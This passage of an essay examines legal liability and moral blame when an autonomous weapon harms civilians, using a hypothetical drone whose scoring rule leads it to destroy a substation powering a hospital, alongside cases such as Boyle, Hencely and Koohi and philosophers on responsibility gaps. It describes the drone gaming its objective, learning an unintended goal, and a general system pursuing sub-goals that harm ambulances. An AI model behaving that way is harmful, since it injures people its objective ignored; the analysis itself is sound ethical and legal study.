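A supplier loses the defence if it knew of a danger and kept quiet about it. If its engineer noticed the pattern in the drone's wrongful test strikes but the company gave officials only the overall reliability figure, it withheld the information they most needed.

Harduvel's widow similarly argued that General Dynamics had told the Air Force about chafing but not about how serious it was. Powell rejected this because no evidence suggested that the company knew more than the Air Force did. The Air Force had already ordered inspections every 100 flying hours and had warned that skipping them could lead to the loss of aircraft systems.

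The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier actually knew about. Harduvel's appeals court had used a stricter test, under which a contractor that played a substantial part in the design had to warn of the design's risks and mention any alternatives it reasonably knew of. Scalia rejected that test, partly because it would discourage contractors from helping with design unless they could find every defect. His worry is reasonable, but his rule leaves a company that never tested its drone near a shared substation better off than one that ran the test and hid the result. The government can reduce this problem by requiring such tests in the contract.

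Once officials receive a report of the first strike, the supplier has less left to disclose. If they keep buying the drone without changing the score, the supplier can argue that they accepted the risk, as the Air Force did with chafing. The report therefore helps the supplier, even though it removes the second commander's excuse.

### Does the government pay instead?

If the supplier wins, that doesn't make the government liable. The defence exists to protect the government's immunity, so a court that applies it doesn't decide whether the official who approved the score was careless. The families could lose their case against the supplier because officials approved the design, and then be unable to sue the government for approving it. Powell admitted that the defence can seem harsh, but pointed out that American service members and their families have guaranteed benefits for injury and death.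 Those benefits don't help patients in a foreign hospital.

Conversely, a supplier can be liable even when the government is also at fault, so who pays is a poor guide to who was to blame. In *Hencely*, a former soldier sued the contractor Fluor over a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors, and the Army had found that Fluor failed to supervise him properly. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that federal law did not block the suit, because *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the military might well share responsibility, since it had cleared a former Taliban member to work on the base. But nobody can sue the military for that, so Fluor might have to pay all the compensation.

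### The USS Vincennes

A supplier may have another defence in combat that doesn't depend on the specification. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by civilian and military aircraft. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

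The Navy's investigators found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They concluded that the system had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to misread the data. The design could still have been defective, because a display can show the right numbers in a way that tired or frightened people are likely to misread.

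Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently and the companies involved in building Aegis for design defects. *Koohi v. United States of America* (Reinhardt, 1992) upheld the dismissal of both claims, so no jury considered whether the design was defective.

The claim against the government failed because Congress has kept the government's immunity for combatant activities in time of war, which Reinhardt took to include undeclared wars. In his view, the immunity applied regardless of how carefully the crew had chosen the target or whether the missiles were "smart". The companies had no immunity of their own, but he held that in combat neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force, and that a successful claim against the suppliers would create one.

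On this reasoning, it makes no difference to liability whether the cause was malfunction, error or specification gaming. Even deliberate misuse would not help the victims. Reinhardt added in a footnote that there would have been no basis for a negligence claim against the companies if the crew had known the aircraft was civilian. The supplier of the substation drone could make the same point about the commander who wanted the hospital to lose power.

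Reinhardt's reasons are more convincing for sailors than for suppliers. He argued that Congress didn't want people to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions in combat, but an engineer who designs a display or writes a score usually has months to think about it. The hospital's patients also differ from the airliner's passengers because nobody directed force at the patients. That difference might not have persuaded Reinhardt, who also thought it made little sense to compensate a few of a war's countless innocent victims. A concurring judge noted that the United States had paid money to the passengers' estates without acknowledging wrongdoing.

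*Hencely* may have weakened the rule. The majority reasoned that combat can block a claim against a contractor, if at all, only when the conduct at issue can reasonably count as the military's own. Firing at Flight 655 was clearly the Navy's decision, but the screen layout may not have been. An autonomous weapon makes the question harder, because the commander decided to launch the drone but the supplier's score selected the substation. The majority doesn't mention *Koohi*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists two other appeals courts as examples of courts whose approach the decision displaced. *Koohi* may therefore survive, since it rests on there being no duty towards the people under attack, which was not the issue at Bagram.

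### The European rules

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It has no general exemption for weapons, whereas the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its wording therefore covers the drone's software, although courts have yet to apply it to a weapon.

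The supplier would have no close equivalent of the *Boyle* defence. A company can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a ministry's specification is normally part of a contract, not a law. Under the directive, courts must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. That could help families after a memory fault, but probably not when the drone followed its score.

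They would still face serious obstacles. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and it is hard to say how much safety people living near a military target are entitled to expect from the weapon. If the hospital is outside the EU, another country's law may govern the claim.

### Writing the law into the contract

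Buyers can also try to prevent the strike by specifying the weapon better. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) argue that Britain's defence ministry should turn its legal duties into specific performance requirements for each use of AI. The ministry's directive on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law, and it tells companies to get their own legal advice. Sari and Evans object that companies can't decide what the law requires of Britain, and that many are too small to employ lawyers who understand the law of war.

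They also describe a change in how armed forces buy software. In the traditional process, officials write a requirement and companies build something to meet it. Many AI companies now develop a product with private money and offer it to the government afterwards, so officials may not discover a legal problem until it is expensive to fix. The ministry then has to choose between paying for a redesign, restricting the weapon's use and taking a legal risk. (In the United States, such a supplier would generally get no help from *Boyle* either, because the defence doesn't usually cover stock products.)

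A detailed requirement might oblige the drone's software to estimate how many civilians depend on a target for power or water, and to ask a person before attacking if the number exceeds a set limit. By the logic of *Boyle*, an American supplier that left this out would lose the defence, because its product wouldn't conform. But if officials set the limit too high, a supplier that followed it exactly would have a strong defence when the hospital lost power.

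Sari and Evans don't think these requirements would be easy to write. Lawyers still disagree about what several of the rules require, so the ministry would have to decide how it interprets proportionality before it could tell a programmer how to calculate it.

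## Does moral blame pass to whoever wrote the objective?

Courts can decide who goes to prison and who pays compensation without deciding who deserves blame. The engineer who never thought about hospitals committed no war crime, and her employer may escape liability because officials approved the score. The patients' families might reasonably blame her anyway, and people who say that the drone "did what it was told" are often inviting them to. Their argument has four steps:

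1. The drone satisfied its objective.
2. Somebody chose that objective.
3. Whoever chooses an objective answers for whatever satisfies it.
4. So the author of the objective is to blame, and there is no responsibility gap.

A responsibility gap is an alleged situation in which a weapon does wrongful harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) comes close to the third step when it describes autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made. On that description, the engineer in effect chose the substation as a target while working at her desk.

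With the original score, the first two steps are true, although "somebody" was really several people. The third step is the doubtful one.

### What "answers for" means

Saying that someone answers for a harm can mean that she helped cause it, that she has a duty to account for it, or that she is culpable, so that others are justified in blaming her.

If it means only causing, the third step is true but nearly trivial. The engineer's score helped to cause the blackout, but so did the enemy's decision to run its radars off the public supply. Nobody blames the electrician who connected the hospital to that substation, though that work also helped to cause the blackout.

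A duty to account for a harm is more demanding. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) describes it as an obligation to explain one's actions and perhaps to apologise. In the paper's example, an injured climber will die without help, and a mountain rescue commander orders rangers to attempt a rescue everyone knows is risky. It fails, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander has to answer for taking the risk, even if the decision was good and nobody should blame the commander for it.

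The third step is plausible with this meaning. People who write an objective that penalizes using munitions but not harming patients owe the patients' families an explanation, even if the omission was an honest mistake. If a commander exploited the omission to cut power to a hospital, he has to account for the attack, so they owe less of an explanation, covering only the omission.

A person is normally culpable only if they could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what might happen. An official who chose the objective carefully but missed something no reasonable person would have noticed isn't culpable.

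The argument therefore uses "answers for" in two senses. The third step is believable as a claim about who must explain the strike, but the conclusion is about who is to blame. That conclusion requires showing that the author was careless or worse, and the score alone isn't enough evidence of that.

The engineer who wrote the objective may be to blame, but that need not make the commander any less to blame. If two officers ignore the same warning about a hospital, neither officer's guilt is halved because the other ignored it too. Saying that blame "passes" to the engineer is also misleading, because it implies that the commander no longer bears it.

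Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on the same ambiguity. Himmelreich suggests that a gap exists when a machine that can act but can't bear responsibility does something nobody is responsible for, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A human planner who picked the substation without asking who else it supplied would be responsible. If the commander and the people who wrote the drone's objective were all careful, several people still have to account for the strike, but perhaps nobody is culpable. Someone who thinks responsibility requires culpability will call this a gap.

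### An office full of clerks

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, the philosopher Michael Robillard (2017) argues that the responsibility gap is an illusion. He reasons that a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it is, it is responsible for what it does, but it may also have rights, and making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have done otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, which he considers morally no different from an unforeseeable malfunction.

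In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the journal article behind that post, he describes a weapon that isn't an agent as a social institution in physical form. Suppose the ministry had printed the scoring rule in a manual and hired clerks to do the sums. The clerks had worked out 39 and 36 and telephoned a pilot, who had bombed the substation. People would ask who wrote the manual, who approved it, and why the clerks had no way to query the result, and nobody would say that the office had acted by itself.

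The comparison is persuasive, but one difference counts against the people who wrote the drone's objective. A clerk might have had a sister in that hospital, or wondered what else the substation supplied. The drone's software uses only the three terms in its score, so the people who chose them have to be more careful than someone writing a manual.

Robillard's view doesn't support the third step, though. He makes responsibility depend on what each person knew and could have done, so he can deny that there is a responsibility gap without blaming whoever wrote the objective. A reader commented under his post that even if there is no gap in principle, there may be one in practice because everyone's contribution is so hard to trace and weigh. This seems likely, given how little evidence military investigators tend to have.

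### Machines that learn from experience

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article about learning machines in general. According to Gaeta's summary in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), such machines learn by interacting with their surroundings, so they inevitably make mistakes while in use, and nobody can trace those mistakes back to their developers or users. Society must then either accept that no one is responsible for them or give up the machines and their benefits.

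In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. It hasn't misidentified the soldiers or misunderstood its orders. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

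Sparrow gives two reasons why the programmers may not be responsible. First, they may have told the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and then the people who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. Second, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander didn't control the weapon's choice either, and Sparrow thinks nobody can punish a machine unless it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling.

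He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be able to bear responsibility for deaths in war. He thinks we owe this to our enemies as a minimal form of respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) instead defend the use of these weapons within just war theory and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

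Sparrow's argument does not cover every autonomous weapon. He accepts that existing ones resemble long-range artillery, where shells can land off target and the officer who orders the firing is responsible. The substation drone has three fixed terms in its score and learns nothing in flight, so the same comparison applies to it. An engineer therefore can't use his argument to claim that the drone's autonomy broke the link between her work and what happened to the hospital.

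His point about declared limitations is a direct objection to the third step. An engineer who warns the buyer that the score ignores indirect harm still helped write the objective, but much of the responsibility for using it has moved to the people who launch the drone. The warning has to be specific, because "may attack unintended targets" is true of almost any weapon and wouldn't lead anyone to ask about substations. And if she knows that nobody will read the warning, she has done little to protect the patients.

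The comparison with parents is weaker because engineers can often switch off a weapon's learning before it leaves the factory, while parents can't stop a grown child from learning. Manufacturers also keep updating the software in weapons they have sold, so they retain some control over it.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is better, and it counts against Robillard's claim that there is nothing between a tool and a responsible agent. Children can make decisions in battle that their commanders don't control, but they aren't fully responsible for those decisions. People still blame a warlord for sending children to fight, and don't usually think he is less to blame because the killers in his army were 12 years old. Someone who deploys a weapon that nobody can predict or control may deserve blame for similar reasons.

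### What the commander controls

Himmelreich objects to the assumption that commanders lack control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

- if the person gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if the person didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who tells a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether there is a risk of it bombing something, since without his order it bombs nothing. He may not control whether it bombs a particular building, because in a similar situation it might have picked another. Himmelreich thinks control over the risk is all the control that responsibility requires. He compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is obviously responsible, even though he doesn't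 control which victim dies.

Applied to the drone, the definition has a surprising result. Whenever four radars share a substation that one munition can destroy, the original score will put the substation first. The commander who launches it at such a site therefore controls the particular strike, even if he expects it to hit the radars. If a random memory fault sends the drone there, he controls only the risk, because in most similar situations the memory would have worked. By this test he has more control over specification gaming than over a malfunction. (Himmelreich leaves open which situations are "relevantly similar". If they include sites where the radars have their own generators, the commander controls only the risk in both cases.)

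The first commander lacked knowledge. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon might hit the wrong target, and that armed forces will test these weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction. This gives the commander a duty to explain why he took the risk, but it doesn't show that he is culpable for the blackout, since anyone who fires a weapon knows that something might go wrong. Himmelreich himself says that blame depends on further facts, such as what evidence the commander had and whether he was negligent or reckless.

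The engineer does worse on the same test of control. After she finishes the score, nothing happens unless somebody launches the drone, so the blackout doesn't reliably follow from her work. This doesn't clear her, because Himmelreich offers the test as only one way of having control and sets developers aside. But it suggests that if one person has to answer for the strike, the deployer is a better candidate than the engineer. Wood (2024) similarly thinks that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. That principle is about as sweeping as the third step, but it puts responsibility on the deployer.

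### Volunteering for blame

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard accept that it would be unfair to impose responsibility for results that nobody could predict. In 2022 they proposed that designers, developers and deployers could instead accept that responsibility in advance. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, explains that they call this a "moral gambit". The people involved know that the weapon may do something unexpected, hope that it won't, and agree to be morally responsible if it does.

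The gambit has advantages. A named person takes responsibility before the launch, and expecting to answer for the result gives that person a reason to ask difficult questions, such as whether the weapon could hit a substation. Taddeo and Blanchard restrict the gambit to non-lethal weapons, which they classify by purpose rather than effect. A drone sent to destroy unstaffed radars might therefore qualify, even if it could kill people by cutting a hospital's power.

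But a promise can create a duty to explain, apologise and make amends more easily than it can create guilt. A colonel who volunteers to take the blame for a drone he had nothing to do with may deserve admiration, but he still isn't the person who left out the patients. The gambit also has to be voluntary. An engineer who never agreed to it hasn't accepted responsibility for "whatever satisfies" her score, which the third step requires.

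Chomanski doubts that armed forces would keep such promises. He cites an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon acknowledged a tragic mistake and punished nobody. People had chosen that target, so responsibility should have been easier to trace than it would be with an autonomous weapon. He also quotes Amnesty International's finding that American military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts and lets commanders decide which cases go to trial.

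If armed forces did enforce the gambit, Chomanski expects the opposite problem, because people might refuse to use a weapon that would save lives. He compares this with drug regulation in the early 1980s, when American reviewers were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, while the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Officials get blamed far more often for harm caused by what they approve than for harm that approval would have prevented. The worry is reasonable, though it applies to any system that punishes bad decisions, and the Kabul case suggests that excessive caution isn't the more urgent problem.

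### Blaming a group

Responsibility could also be spread across many people. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that a military hierarchy already distributes responsibility across its levels, with people at each level limiting what those below them may do. He thinks that if autonomous weapons operate inside that hierarchy, their creators and their civilian and military superiors can all be responsible. Isaac Taylor goes further and suggests that an organisation as a whole may have controlled the outcome and may be responsible for it.

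These views are most convincing when four people each know only one of the facts needed to predict the strike. A criminal court can't combine what they knew, but people judging the organisation morally can. Someone decided to keep the teams apart, and someone failed to set up a meeting where a tester could mention power equipment to a person who knew about the hospital, so the organisation failed even if none of the four was especially careless.

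An organisation can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, but it can't feel guilty, and blaming it can make it easier for the members who worked on the drone to avoid examining their own decisions. Collective blame therefore seems right as an addition to individual blame, but not as a replacement for it.

Oimann's (2023) survey of the debate sorts writers by whether they think responsibility gaps exist, whether the gaps pose a new moral problem, and whether that problem can be solved. Matthias and Sparrow think that gaps can arise and that the only sure remedy is not to use the machines. Taddeo and Blanchard also accept that there is a gap, but think people can sometimes close it by agreement. Robillard and Schulzke deny that autonomous weapons create a special gap, while Himmelreich mainly denies that a lack of control creates one. None of these writers has to accept that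 whoever wrote an objective is to blame for every outcome that satisfies it.

### When weapons become more general

Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different kinds of weapon. Gaeta, citing a 2023 taxonomy by Nathan Gabriel Wood, says that autonomous weapons vary too much in their technology for people to generalise about responsibility gaps.

| Type of weapon | Did the strike satisfy the stated objective? | What could the objective's author have foreseen? |
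|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring rule | Yes | The strike itself, given a map of the power supply |
| Trained behaviour | Not if the weapon learned a different goal | That it might learn something unwanted, but perhaps not what |
| System that forms its own sub-goals | Probably, if the objective is broad | Very little about particular attacks |

The argument is most persuasive for a fixed rule like the drone's original score, because its author can check it for missing harms. But when the author can easily predict how a rule will behave, its users often can too. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes this point about weapons that recognise military equipment by its signature. If an anti-tank weapon might mistake construction vehicles for tanks, commanders can expect that mistake, and the fault may lie in using the weapon near a building site. So when a rule's author has been careless,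 the user often has been too.

The argument fails at the first step for the drone that learned to wreck the nearest large piece of power equipment, because the strike didn't satisfy the repaired score. Blame more likely belongs to the people who designed the exercises or decided that the drone had passed enough tests. They may not have known what it had learned, but philosophers often trace responsibility for an unforeseen harm to an earlier decision within someone's control. Sending the drone to war after testing it only at sites with their own generators could be such a decision.

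Now suppose a more general system receives the objective "keep the enemy's aircraft on the ground for a week". It forms the sub-goal of cutting off their fuel, then that of closing the road the fuel lorries take, and it destroys a bridge that ambulances also need. The aircraft stay on the ground, so the first step of the argument is true again. But thousands of other plans would also have satisfied the objective, and its author could not have imagined most of them. As objectives become broader, the third step implies that their authors must answer for more acts, which they are less able to foresee.

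That weakens the case for blaming the author for the choice of bridge, but there is still a case for blaming whoever gave such a broad objective to a system that had bombs. A gangster who tells a ruthless employee to "sort it out, I don't care how" can't escape blame for an arson by saying he never mentioned it. Anyone who lets the system keep learning after delivery without further tests also takes a risk with other people's lives. Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, concludes that autonomous weapons are problematic at present because they lack predictability. That unpredictability is a poor excuse for someone who knew about it and deployed the weapon anyway.

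Sparrow could reply that blame for risking lives isn't the same as blame for these deaths, and that the relatives still wouldn't learn why the system chose this bridge. He would have a point. Since no human chose the bridge, nobody could give the relatives a human reason for the choice, even if someone could explain why the army took the risk.

### Malfunctions have authors too

The four-step argument assumes that specification gaming leads back to a person while a malfunction is just bad luck. But people also selected the memory chip, installed it, and signed the inspection form. One could argue that whoever chose the chip is to blame for whatever it does when it fails, but few people would accept that without asking whether the fault was foreseeable and whether a reasonable inspection would have found it. The same questions should apply to the person who chose the objective.

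A person who causes a malfunction can deserve more blame than one who writes a bad objective. Suppose a technician ticks the box for a memory test he never ran, while the official who wrote the objective spent a month looking for gaps and missed one. If the memory fails and the drone hits a hospital, the technician deserves more blame than the official would if the gap she missed had caused the strike.

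Some philosophers think that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments and attitudes, whether or not they had control over it. This is a reason to treat the two cases differently, because a score that deducts a point for each munition and nothing for each patient seems to reflect a judgment about what matters, and a cracked chip doesn't. It may also explain why the families would find the score more insulting. But the engineer was probably just inattentive, and a technician who skips a test because only foreigners will suffer shows a worse attitude.

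A gap in a weapon's objective is usually easier to find before launch than a random fault, so it is more often fair to say "you should have known" after specification gaming than after a malfunction. But this is fair because people had the chance to find the problem, and they have the same chance when a fault appears in every inspection report.

The commander's part doesn't depend on this difference either. Gaeta argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon is always the user's act, even when a system failure makes the weapon strike something the user didn't intend. She is writing about legal responsibility and doesn't claim that every user is guilty. But her view removes the moral excuse that the attack was never the commander's own.

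### "It did what it was told" as an excuse

A soldier who says he did what he was told is asking to be blamed less. A drone bears no blame, so the same excuse made for a drone benefits someone connected with it.

The engineer can say that she built what the requirement specified. This is a good defence if she had no reason to suspect a gap, or if she noticed one and told the people who could fix it. It is weaker if she understood scoring and the official didn't, since he was relying on her to foresee its consequences. Ignoring indirect harm was also never part of the requirement.

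The official can say that he left the technical details to engineers and the legal ones to commanders, which is reasonable if he checked that someone had accepted each part. If he assumed that the engineers would think about civilians, and they assumed that he already had, their assumption doesn't excuse his.

The operator can say that the machine chose the substation, and that may be a good excuse if his briefing gave him no reason to ask what else the drone might attack. If it did and he didn't ask, he gave up a decision that was his to make. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be that commanders will use it as a pretext for surrendering their responsibility for judgment. Filler thinks competition with technologically capable rivals adds to the danger, because commanders come to fear hesitation. That fear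 may justify a quick decision during an air raid, but it doesn't explain why nobody read a one-page score in the months before.

Robillard worries that talk of responsibility gaps encourages the same detachment among designers, programmers and users, who may stop asking whether they were at fault. Telling people that whoever wrote the objective is to blame could have a similar effect on everyone else. The commander would have no reason to ask about the power supply, and the tester would have no reason to send the email.
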